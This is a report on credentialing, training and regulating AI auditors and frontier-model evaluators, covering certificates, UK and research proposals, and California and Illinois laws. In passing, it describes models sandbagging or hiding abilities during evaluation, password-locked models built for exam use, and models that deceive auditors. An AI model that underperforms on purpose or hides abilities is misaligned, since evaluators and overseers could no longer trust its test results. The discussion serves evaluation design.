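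An issuer may hold this accreditation for some of its certificates but not others, so buyers should check each one. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* lists four privacy credentials but not the AIGP. ISACA's 2025 candidate guide lists CISA and three other established certifications but not the AAIA. However, *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*, an entry in the American occupations database O*NET OnLine, describes the AAIA as accredited. ISACA may have obtained accreditation for the AAIA since the guide appeared, or the database may be wrong.

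None of these three standards shows whether a particular model is safe. Suppose a developer's rules require testing whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The ISO/IEC 42001 auditor finds a written procedure, a manager responsible for it, signed results for the last five models and a plan for dealing with failures. The company deserves its certificate, but if the test consists of 20 easy questions with little bearing on weapons, all five models may have passed without anyone learning whether they were dangerous. A good auditor might ask why the company chose that test, but she can complete the audit without running the model.

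ISO/IEC 42006 does not close that gap, because it applies only to audits of management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. When it came out, Esther Mallowah, the ICAEW's head of technology policy, warned that people sometimes mistake it for a standard for all AI audits. Testing a model has the opposite limitation, since a good result for one model is little evidence that the company will test the next one properly.

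### How people learn to test frontier models

According to ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), Cari Miller, who founded a research centre on AI governance, told an ICAEW conference in May 2025 that there was no university course in AI assurance and that people had to teach themselves. Miller divided the work into oversight (a company's policies and processes), performance (statistical study of how well a system works) and design (how data moves through it). She thought each needed different specialists.

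The International Programme on AI Evaluation is close to a university course in the performance part. The 150-hour course has 40 places and first ran from February to May 2026. Students worked online and then spent a week in Valencia. The modules included experimental methods, benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Each module had a small practical project, and teams finished by designing and carrying out an original evaluation. Smaller workshops covered cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

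The programme offered a diploma worth 15 European credits, a quarter of a year's full-time study. Its organisers hoped to turn the pilot into a master's degree and argued that academic credentials could help decision-makers judge whose work to rely on. An intake of forty people would be tiny for accountancy, but it is large compared with METR's six-person team inside Anthropic.

Other newcomers take shorter routes. ARENA and ML4Good run bootcamps, BlueDot Impact teaches online, and MATS, a research fellowship, places participants with experienced researchers who supervise a project. A mentor can teach a fellow things that aren't in a syllabus, such as when a surprisingly good result probably means the test is broken. But fellows with different mentors may learn different habits, so a fellowship is a weaker source of uniform practice than a common course.

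Research training also rewards fellows for inventing new tests, but auditors often need to repeat an existing test carefully enough that another auditor would get the same result. The Valencia programme's final project also emphasises original work. Its taught modules are more likely to lead evaluators to work in the same way, if only because they provide a common vocabulary. The organisers observed that people use "evaluation" for both benchmarking and red-teaming, which leaves gaps in their knowledge of the available methods.

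It is too early to judge the Valencia programme by its graduates' careers. Because the organisers chose the 40 participants, even good results could reflect that selection more than the teaching.

Large firms train their own people. Gareth James, a partner at EY, told the ICAEW conference that anyone who assures an AI system should have used such systems and helped build them. EY staff get this experience through a scheme called Client Zero, in which they try out AI on the firm's internal systems before offering it to clients. EY also awards its own badges, from bronze to platinum. This training may well be better than a course that ends in a multiple-choice test, but it teaches EY's way of working, so it will probably strengthen the firm's house style.

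### Which credential fits a frontier audit?

Suppose a developer gives its model 50 hacking tasks. The model solves ten, and the developer concludes that the model is not dangerous. An auditor has to judge whether that 20% reflects the model's full ability. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out that ability, and poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless.

She could start with the records of what the model did. They might show that it tried and failed on 25 tasks and refused the other 15. A model that refuses a task on one occasion may still be able to do it. If a version trained not to refuse solved nine of those 15 tasks, the score would rise from 20% to 38%.

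She would also ask how many attempts the model had. If it has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A real attacker could make thousands of attempts. The model might also have done better with a web browser or more time, or it might have been sandbagging.

No published syllabus for the certificates above lists elicitation. Testing techniques are one of 17 topics in the AAIA and could include a question on elicitation, but nothing in the list of skills suggests it. Model testing is in the smallest of the AAIR's three parts. The AIGP covers testing as something a company must govern, and IEEE's course concentrates on its four ethical criteria. A lead auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 learns to ask whether the developer has a testing process and follows it.

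BABL's certificate comes closer, because its statistics course teaches students to compare the conditions a test covered with all the conditions in which people might use the system. A student who learned this might well ask about refusals and repeated attempts. But BABL designed the course to let auditors without a technical background talk to technical specialists, and its sample case involves CVs.

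The International Programme on AI Evaluation is the best match because it teaches red-teaming and evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and its students carry out an evaluation. But a team that chooses another topic for its final project could earn the diploma without having judged anyone's elicitation.

An AAIA holder would be more useful in another part of the same audit, finding out who at the developer can switch off a model's monitoring, whether the company records such changes and what happens after an incident. The AAIA covers access, change control and incident response, which auditors of computer systems have long experience of checking. A machine-learning researcher might never think to ask for the change log. This supports Desai's point that neither background qualifies someone for the whole job, and suggests that a client should look for a team whose members hold different credentials.

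A regulator would therefore be mistaken to treat any one of these certificates as proof that someone can audit frontier AI. Requiring the AAIA, for instance, would exclude many of the people best able to judge elicitation and admit many who had never tested a model.

### What an examination shows when AI can pass it

AI models can now pass many professional examinations, so a correct answer no longer shows that a person produced it, and supervision matters more. ISACA bans notes, phones and calculators. A candidate who takes the AAIA at home must show the room to a webcam, then hold up a mirror or phone so that the supervisor can see the screen, keyboard and edges of the monitor. In India, mainland China and Hong Kong, ISACA offers the examination only at test centres. BABL supervises its candidates over Zoom.

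The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), whose qualification is on ISACA's entry list, decided to end remote exams from March 2026, except in special circumstances, because AI had made cheating harder to prevent. Bodies that certify AI auditors have at least as much reason to worry about cheating, since their candidates may know AI tools unusually well.

A little undetected cheating can make a certificate much weaker evidence that its holder knows the material. Suppose 100 people sit an examination, and the 60 who know the material all pass. If 10% of the other 40 pass by luck, there are 64 new certificate holders, and 94% of them know the material. If 20 of those 40 instead secretly use an AI model and pass, and two of the other 20 pass by luck, there are 82 holders. Only 73% of them know the material, and a client cannot tell which ones do.

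ISACA has an advantage over newer issuers in deterring cheating, because a candidate who breaks its rules can lose her membership and every ISACA certification she holds, including the CISA that may have got her the job. Someone who cheats on a stand-alone certificate risks only that certificate and her fee. Still, cheating cases in accountancy show that people with valuable licences cheat when they expect nobody to check.

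A secure examination still shows that a candidate can recall the material without help. Recall has some value in an interview with a developer's engineers, where an auditor who doesn't know what fine-tuning is will miss a misleading answer. It is less useful at a desk, where she can ask a model to define explainability. There she has more need of the judgement to tell when the model is wrong, which multiple-choice questions with one best answer hardly test.

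Take-home work shows a candidate's judgement better but makes cheating easier. A candidate who does BABL's practical project unsupervised could ask an AI model to write much of it, as could a student on almost any online course. Examiners could question candidates about their projects in person, which would expose those who didn't understand what they had submitted.

Another solution is to allow any AI tools and measure what the candidate adds. To test elicitation, examiners could prepare 20 models that score badly on a test of hacking. Ten would lack the skill, and the examiners would have trained the other ten to hide it unless the prompt contained a password. Candidates would have to identify which models were hiding the skill, so nobody could do well by distrusting every low score.

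The examiners would first test the AI tools alone. If the tools classified 12 models correctly and a candidate using them got 13, a client would learn more from her certificate about the tools than about her. A candidate who got 18 would have shown skill of her own. The examination would cost far more than 90 multiple-choice questions, and the examiners would have to repeat the comparison whenever the tools improved, since a candidate who added a lot in 2026 might add nothing a year later.

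## Who is trying to build a profession of AI auditors, and how?

No certificate on sale has become the accepted sign of a competent AI auditor. Several groups want to go beyond certificates and create a profession, with agreed entry requirements, a code of conduct and a body that can expel people who break it. The British government has a programme to create such a profession, and researchers have published detailed designs for one.

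### Why Britain started with people

The British programme began with the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025. Officials estimated that more than 500 companies in Britain offered AI assurance and that the sector employed about 12,500 people, but they could not say how good the work was. Buyers also had little evidence to judge it by, because the quality of the existing certificates was unclear and none were issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

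The government considered three remedies. It could support certification or registration of the people who do the work. It could support certification of their processes, so that a firm might earn a quality mark for how it runs a bias audit. Or it could rely on UKAS to accredit the firms.

Officials thought the market was not ready for process certification or the accreditation of firms. Certifying a process can be slow and expensive. They cited a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. AI assurance firms also combine their processes differently for each client. Above all, best practice was still emerging, so a quality mark might imply a consensus that didn't exist and make it harder for firms to update their methods. Firms'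 services also varied too much for one general set of accreditation requirements, and there were few standards to accredit them against.

The remaining option was to certify people. The government expected certified staff to help good firms win customers, and official backing to show newcomers which qualifications were worth having. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, had already called for a register of assurance professionals.

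The government's objection to certifying processes also applies to certifying people. An examiner who asks how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task needs a right answer to mark against, and practitioners may not agree on one. But certifying people has an advantage when methods change quickly, because an auditor who drops an outdated test keeps her certificate, while a firm with a certified process would need approval for the changed process.

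Even for people, the government wrote that setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature". It decided to convene a consortium to do the preparatory work, with certification or registration to follow. It suggested starting with auditors because auditing is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance. One precedent is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common standard of competence for cybersecurity workers and recognises specialisms within it.

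Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that assurance firms mostly trained their own AI auditors, because outside courses were expensive or had little practical use. Firms that train their own people tend to develop their own ways of working, so a national skills framework could make auditors' work more uniform if firms built their courses around it.

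### The consortium's first year

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, with an initial term of one year. BCS leads it, with Emma McGuigan as chair and BCS's chief executive, Sharron Gunn, as vice-chair. The other organisations in the core group are UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Lara Groves works. The group also includes two independent experts, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith.

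BCS lists five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year:

| Workstream | Due in the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of what assurance professionals need to know and be able to do |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code, and a process for registering people who follow it |
| Information access | Requirements for the information that different kinds of assurance need |
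| Data standards and international interoperability | Recommendations on data standards and on making the British framework work abroad |
| Building the profession | A vision paper, with recommendations on growth and future professionalisation |

If the consortium delivers everything on time, it will give British auditors a common vocabulary and rules of conduct, but no test method or pass mark. Two auditors could therefore still test the same model differently and disagree about the result.

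The work on information access may change practice more than the code of ethics will. In the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, reading a code of ethics had no observable effect on software developers' decisions. But if a client refuses to hand over system logs, an auditor can point to a published list of what auditors need to see. The government has also said it will look for ways to put such guidelines into effect. The register could give the code some force, but while registration is voluntary, an auditor removed from it can keep working.

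The core group includes no specialist tester of frontier models, such as METR or Apollo Research. Its composition makes the skills framework more likely to start from quality management and standards than from machine-learning research. Specialist testers may still contribute as observers or through the consortium's industry advisory group. The trade association techUK leads the advisory group. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026) names AI auditing as the likely starting point for certification.

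Some members also have something to gain. BCS would be an obvious home for a register, and its *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* says that BCS's recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap". BSI sells algorithm audits and AI management system certification, and it is helping to define what makes an auditor competent. These interests give both organisations a reason to prefer a profession that looks like the ones they already serve. That doesn't make their advice wrong, and few organisations know how to run a register unless they have run one.

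Progress is hard for outsiders to judge. In a September speech covered in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026), BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, said that people still used the term "assurance" in slightly different ways and that career routes were still developing. In a BCS survey, four out of five members wanted recognised ethics training or certification in AI. In early December, about halfway through the consortium's year, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway" but named no finished document.

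### What practitioners expect of certification

The interviews Groves and colleagues published in July 2025 show some of the disagreements the consortium will have to settle. Nearly all of the 15 practitioners and experts thought certification or accreditation would be useful. They didn't expect any one person to have all the technical, legal and risk-management knowledge an audit requires, and preferred a team of specialists who could explain their work to one another.

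This makes it harder to decide what an individual certificate should cover. An examination that requires a pass in all three subjects will favour people who know a little of each, but if candidates can choose their subjects, two certified auditors may share almost no expertise. Groves and colleagues recommend modular "tracks", which would let a lawyer and a data scientist qualify separately. A client would then have to check that the team as a whole had the expertise the job required.

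The interviewees disagreed on who should certify auditors, and many suggested their own organisation. Giving government or a national accreditation scheme some role had more support, and one person proposed UKAS. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted body, organisations with other priorities could capture the field.

Some interviewees also doubted that certification would make practice more uniform or more effective. Clients often can't tell a demanding certificate from one that, as one participant put it, just looks nice. Experienced auditors already have work and may not bother to apply. If mainly newcomers get certified, the certificate could become a sign of inexperience, and clients who insist on one will tend to hire less experienced auditors.

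A syllabus may also go out of date before its first students have much experience. One interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Re-examining auditors regularly would help only if the examiners keep up with new methods.

Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and several interviewees had a stake in a certification scheme. No one compared the work of certified and uncertified auditors. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the likely disputes than of the effects of certification.

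### A credential with specialisms

Brundage and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program to deal with the problem of specialisation. (They use "accreditation" for people as well as organisations.) Every auditor in the program would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in particular subjects, such as biosecurity, information security, alignment or the evaluation of capabilities.

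People without the credential could still do limited work on audits, such as technical analysis. This would avoid a problem with accountancy's 150-hour rule, which kept capable people out. A doctoral student who is good at drawing out a model's hidden abilities could work on an audit straight away, while an accredited colleague took responsibility for the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues see many potential auditors in universities and suggest extra training for academic researchers.

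Audit organisations could also earn accreditation, based on their credentialed staff and quality management. Governments might require accreditation for anyone who audits the AI they buy. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that inspects American accounting firms. It would be a private non-profit so that it could pay more than a government agency, but government would have the final say on its standards. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

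One inspection method they mention is having a second auditor, with the same access, repeat an audit. That would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat. It would also provide evidence, which AI auditing almost entirely lacks, on how often two qualified auditors reach the same conclusion about the same company.

The proposal is much less specific about how to examine candidates. An endorsement in alignment could require a multiple-choice test or a week spent looking for a planted fault, and the scheme's value depends heavily on which it is. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would be among the first to seek accreditation, although contributors did not necessarily endorse every recommendation.

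### A credential tied to payment

Kalkar and colleagues put more weight on what candidates can do. They want evaluators to prove that they can design an evaluation, apply a method, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. An accredited body would certify evaluators, perhaps with separate certificates for particular sectors or regions, and they would have to renew their certification periodically.

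Under the proposal, certified evaluators would work for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which check AI systems against set criteria. A government agency or a standalone institution would decide which organisations qualify. An IVO would keep its approval only if its staff held current certificates. The approval would cover defined kinds of work, so an IVO that could assess AI tutors in schools would not automatically be allowed to assess a model's hacking skills. Inspectors would review some of each IVO's work, choosing some cases at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had complained.

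This proposal differs most from the British one in how evaluators are paid. AI companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the IVO for each job. A company could object that the chosen IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, provided that certified evaluators had done the work and followed a plan approved in advance.

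This would make the certificate worth far more to its holder than a voluntary one, because if she lost it, she could no longer do any work the fund pays for. A modest chance of being caught might then deter her from writing a lenient report.

The fund would also adopt two of the four changes that worked in Gujarat, paying auditors centrally and not letting clients choose them, but not the bonus for accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly rule out paying evaluators more for finding more failures, since that would reward false alarms. But the Gujarat bonus depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, so an auditor gained nothing by exaggerating. The nearest equivalent in the IVO plan is that the administrator would consider earlier quality reviews when assigning new work.

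Kalkar and colleagues suggest modelling a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential on the IAPP's AI Governance Professional certificate. This part of their plan seems mistaken, because the certificate is awarded through a multiple-choice exam, which can't show whether someone can run an evaluation. Their other idea, borrowing proficiency tests from forensic science, fits their aims much better.

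The plan also needs legislation, because companies are unlikely to volunteer for a fund that takes away their choice of evaluator. Most of the institutions it describes do not exist yet. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and a compulsory market for independent evaluation could benefit organisations like it.

### Proficiency tests in forensic science

Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests because nobody can look up the right answer in a real case. A test provider might send many laboratories the same set of fingerprints, ask which ones match, and check the answers against its record of whose prints they are. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the competence and impartiality of these providers.

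In an ordinary proficiency test, examiners know that they are being tested. They may take longer than usual or ask a colleague to check their answer, so the results show what they can do rather than how they normally work. A blind test shows their normal work, because staff who know the answer make up a case, complete with paperwork, and slip it in among the real ones.

The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas has run blind tests since 2015, in fields including fingerprints, firearms and drug analysis. By the end of 2018 its quality staff had submitted 973 samples, and analysts had recognised only 51 as tests. Blind tests check the whole laboratory, including how staff handle evidence and whether supervisors catch mistakes.

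Kalkar and colleagues recommend blind tests for AI evaluators "where feasible". An open test would be fairly easy to organise. A professional body could give ten firms the same model, with the same planted faults, and compare their reports. This would measure both the firms' agreement with each other and their accuracy.

A blind test of an auditor would need the client's help. For example, a developer could agree to let one employee copy a test model without the second approval its rules require, and leave the evidence in the access log. The auditor would know that one of her audits that year would contain a planted fault, but not which one. If she signed off on the control without reading the log, the professional body would find out and correct her report before anyone relied on it.

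The developer could warn the auditor about the test, particularly if she is friendly and it wants her to keep her certificate. Evaluators who spend months inside a company might also hear about the test from its staff. Houston could submit hundreds of test samples because a crime laboratory handles thousands of cases, but there are few frontier audits in which to hide a test.

Such tests can't measure an auditor's detection rate precisely unless they include many faults. If an auditor finds eight of ten planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from 44% to 97%. If she finds 80 of 100, it narrows to between 71% and 87%. Open tests could cover 100 small faults within weeks, but blind tests at one a year would take a century. Open tests will therefore have to provide most of the evidence about individual AI auditors, while blind tests could show whether auditors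 as a group do worse when tests are unannounced.

Kalkar and colleagues point out that passing a test doesn't prove that the method works on real cases. A perfect score shows only that an AI auditor can find the kinds of fault that examiners know how to plant, and a model that has learned to deceive people by itself may hide its deception in some other way.

### The case for accrediting firms

In November 2026, two people from audit firms called for rules about who may do the audits promised in the White House Accord. Desai, who runs Schellman, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of audit quality. She would add accreditation "where appropriate", so she sees it as a supplement to personal qualifications. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living*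 (2026), that a credible audit market also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

There is a good case for going further than Desai and accrediting firms first. The firm signs the contract, sets the budget and decides how many log entries its auditors check. An auditor with an excellent certificate can do little if her employer allows two days for work that takes ten. An accreditor can inspect the firm's budget and manual, then watch its staff at work.

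Some conflicts of interest are also visible only to someone who looks at a firm's whole list of clients. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and later reviews them. The consultant and the auditor may be different people, each with a clean record and a valid certificate.

But accreditation needs a standard, and the available ones don't cover the skills needed to test AI models. A body that meets ISO/IEC 42006 is competent to certify AI management systems, but meeting the standard is little evidence that its staff can tell when a model is hiding an ability. If regulators required accreditation today, they would favour firms that audit management systems over the non-profits that have tested frontier models for years.

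Desai and Sullivan work for firms that would gain from this. Schellman already sells accredited assurance, so an accreditation rule would send it customers and raise costs for new competitors. Their concern about undercutting is still reasonable. If an honest audit costs $500,000 and a superficial one $100,000, and both produce the same one-page statement, the honest firm will lose business until customers can tell the two audits apart.

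Both of the researchers' designs check people as well as firms, by making an organisation's status depend partly on its staff's credentials. This seems right, because either check alone would leave a gap. The cost would fall most heavily on small evaluators, so Kalkar and colleagues would let a small IVO meet the quality-management requirement with written protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of a compliance department.

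### Joint guidance from government institutes

Evaluators can also come to work more alike by following the same written method, whoever trained them. The European Union and nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya, have formed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to develop common ways of measuring advanced AI. It grew out of an earlier network of AI safety institutes. Its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers tests that a computer runs and marks.

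The guidance describes an evaluator's work in order. She first decides why she is testing the model and defines exactly what she wants to measure. She then looks for existing tests that measure it, and checks that they aren't so easy that every leading model gets nearly full marks. Next she writes down her procedure, tries to draw out the model's full ability, runs the test and checks it for errors. If another AI model does the marking, she compares a sample of its marks with human judgements.

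The network says evaluators should always mark different models' answers by the same criteria. But they may need to give each model different instructions to find out the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak. Evaluators who adjust their prompts should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the result, so that a second evaluator can repeat the work.

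This is closer to what frontier evaluators do than anything in the published syllabuses of the main certificates. A certifying body could quickly build a practical exam on it. For example, candidates could be asked to find the problems in a test that has a badly chosen prompt and a faulty marking program.

But the guidance leaves out much of the hardest work. It mostly concerns what models can do, and excludes tests of how they tend to behave, attempts to break their safeguards, and studies of how much they help a person carry out a task. It refers evaluators of AI agents to other documents. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so two evaluators who follow every step could get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. The guidance is voluntary, and the network does not check who follows it.

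### Is it too early? Accountancy's history

The British government is not alone in thinking that AI auditing may be too young for a formal profession. A column that Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, introduces to accountants complains that an Illinois law requires an audit and "describes a profession that does not exist". If a profession has to wait for settled methods, accountancy should have settled its methods first. It did things in a different order:

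| Year | Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | Accountants in Edinburgh form a society, which receives a royal charter the next year | Fear that a reform of bankruptcy law would take away much of their work |
| 1887 | Accountants in the United States form their first national body | The example of the British institutes, and British accountants working in America |
| 1896 | New York creates the title of certified public accountant, with an examination | A campaign by accountants for legal recognition |
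| 1917 | The American accountants' institute offers state boards a common examination | State examinations that varied widely |
| 1933 | Congress requires audited accounts from companies that offer securities to the public | The stock market crash of 1929 |
| 1939 | The institute tells auditors to observe stock counts and confirm debts with customers | A fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins |
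| 1948 | The institute's members approve general auditing standards | A federal rule of 1941 that auditors must say whether they had followed such standards |

American accountants had a professional body for half a century, and a common examination for 22 years, before their institute responded to the McKesson fraud. The law began requiring audits 15 years before the profession approved general standards for them. Some guidance existed earlier, including a 1917 pamphlet on balance-sheet audits, but accountants set up their profession before they had a complete set of rules.

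Britain also required audits before it required qualified auditors. From 1900 every registered company had to appoint an auditor, who did not need to be an accountant. Parliament did not generally restrict the work to members of recognised professional bodies until the late 1940s, nearly a century after the Edinburgh society began. So a law that calls for AI audits before there is a profession to do them is less strange than the Illinois column suggests.

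But the same history shows how little a profession can achieve without good methods. McKesson & Robbins reported assets of about $87 million, of which about $19 million did not exist. Its auditors, from one of the most respected firms in the world, had neither inspected the stock nor written to the customers who supposedly owed money. Many other auditors would have done the same, because normal practice didn't require either step. Auditors had shared examinations and professional membership for decades, but normal practice changed only after the scandal.

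Accountants also had a more settled body of knowledge than AI auditors do. Merchants had used double-entry bookkeeping for centuries, so an examiner in 1896 could set a problem with a right answer. Much of what a frontier evaluator needs to know is only a few years old, and some of it is disputed. Accountancy is also a single successful case, and people are less likely to cite occupations that organised early and then faded.

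Accountants could move slowly, and it took until 1952 for every state to adopt the common examination. But AI developers have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) warns that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

So "too early" is a weak objection to a professional body, a register or a test on the parts of the work that evaluators already agree about, but a better objection to a licence. Nobody has yet shown that any examination identifies people who are good at auditing frontier models, and a licence based on the wrong examination would keep some of them out.

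New York's law of 1896 offers a way to start without that risk. It reserved the title of certified public accountant for people who qualified, but anyone could still do the work. It also let some established accountants qualify without the examination, which brought in experienced people from the start. An AI auditors' body could similarly accept a record of past evaluations in place of an examination. It would need to read those evaluations carefully, since the first members will probably set the examination for everyone else.

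## What do laws require of AI auditors?

California and Illinois passed three laws on AI auditors in 2026, and none of them includes an examination like the one New York created for accountants in 1896. In California, AB 1405 puts auditors on a public register, and SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). In Illinois, SB 315 requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year but leaves them to find a competent one.

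### California's register

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must give the agency its contact details, the state laws it audits under, any certifications it holds and a description of up to 500 words. The auditor must also supply its operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate.

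The law requires no degree, experience or examination. Any firm that completes the form and pays the fee can apparently register, although the scheme resembles licensing in that it bans unregistered auditors. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement.

The register could still make practice more uniform, because the agency will publish what auditors submit. A researcher could compare 50 operating procedures and see which firms test a control by trying to bypass it and which only read the documentation. However, auditors are allowed to redact trade secrets, and some might treat their whole method as a trade secret.

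California also requires registered auditors to be competent. The people a firm assigns to an audit must have the necessary skills between them, which suits a field where few people know both law and machine learning. Nobody checks this in advance, but the agency may investigate after someone reports misconduct, and can then remove the firm from the register. Clients are unlikely to complain about a lenient audit, so enforcement depends largely on reports from the audit firm's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

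The rules on independence are more specific. A firm may not audit a system it helped design, which is the conflict Desai warned about. It may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not look for a job with the client during the audit. Earlier versions of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law has no such waiting period.

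### The accountants' exemption

Licensed accountants and their firms must also register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and report content if they follow their own profession's standards. Those include the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. If the agency decides that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing procedures.

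The exemption covers more than the independence rules. It also covers the requirement for a competent team and a clause that obliges auditors to follow any further competence standards the agency adopts. If the agency later required auditors of frontier models to pass a practical test, the law's wording would oblige a specialist evaluator to comply, but an accounting firm could argue that it already complies because the AICPA's code requires professional competence. California may therefore find it hard to create one credential for all AI auditors.

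The exemption could also help accountants win clients. A cautious developer may prefer an auditor whose professional standards the statute names over a non-profit that has to explain its own. In Abbott's terms, accountants have gained a legal claim to the work without excluding their rivals. Specialists might respond by selling technical tests to accounting firms, which would sign the final reports. The accountants would then decide how much testing an audit opinion needs, and specialists who wanted more would have to persuade them to pay for it.

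Accountants lobbied for a favoured position. In *Building Trust in Emerging Systems* (2026), CalCPA, California's association of certified public accountants, offers its members' methods as a "plug-and-play framework" for AI and warns lawmakers against providers without comparable independence, standards and oversight. The argument has some merit, since accountants already face licensing, discipline and review of their work, and a second set of rules would partly duplicate the first. But their existing oversight was not designed to test whether they can tell when a model is hiding an ability.

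### Verification organisations that nobody has to hire

SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) comes closer to testing competence. It requires the agency to publish criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. Applicants must submit evidence of their qualifications and list their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether they can assess an AI system's risks, employ people with enough technical expertise and stay independent of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

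The law does not say how the agency should make these decisions. It could read applications, or it could give applicants a model with planted faults and see what they find. Supporters of such proficiency tests therefore have about a year to persuade a single agency, which should be easier than persuading a legislature. They will have a formal opportunity to do so, because the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

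SB 813 gives developers little reason to hire an IVO. The law explicitly makes hiring one optional, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. An early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers an advantage in lawsuits over harm from certified models, because courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. The final law treats an audit only as relevant evidence.

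California also dropped a plan to write the standards itself. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the July version of the bill would have created a state commission, including the president of the Board of Accountancy, to set a minimum standard for AI systems and a more demanding one for safety. Under the enacted law, the agency considers existing standards when it chooses IVOs, and each IVO proposes its own methods. Two designated IVOs could therefore both be competent but test different things.

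### Illinois's annual audit

Of the two states, only Illinois requires an audit. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), SB 315 covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law, which includes following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. A company that fails to do so faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

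The text from the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify partly by having hired such people for earlier work. Senator John Curran had complained in committee that he saw nothing in the original bill to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that later amendments clarified who may do the audits. An unqualified person would now have difficulty acting as an auditor, but the law doesn't specify to whom an auditor must demonstrate its competence, or how.

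In practice, the developer will judge first:

| Law | What the auditor must do or show | Who judges competence before the work starts |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Register, describe its methods and list any certifications | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | Apply for designation, with evidence of expertise and independence | The state agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | Have "demonstrated competence" | The developer that hires it |

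NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety plan, but does not have to judge whether the plan is good or the model is dangerous. If the plan says that the company "may" consult outside experts, the auditor has no commitment to check.

Auditors can disagree about whether a developer has kept even a firm promise. Suppose a developer promises to test every new version of a model for its ability to help make biological weapons, but misses one version out of 20. The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", a term the law does not define. One auditor might accept that testing 95% of versions is enough, while another might not because the missed version was the most capable.

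### Who decides what is "generally accepted"?

Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no such standards exist for frontier AI safety. California's AB 1405 requires "widely recognized industry standards" only where appropriate ones are available. SB 315 has no such exception, so someone will have to decide what its requirement means.

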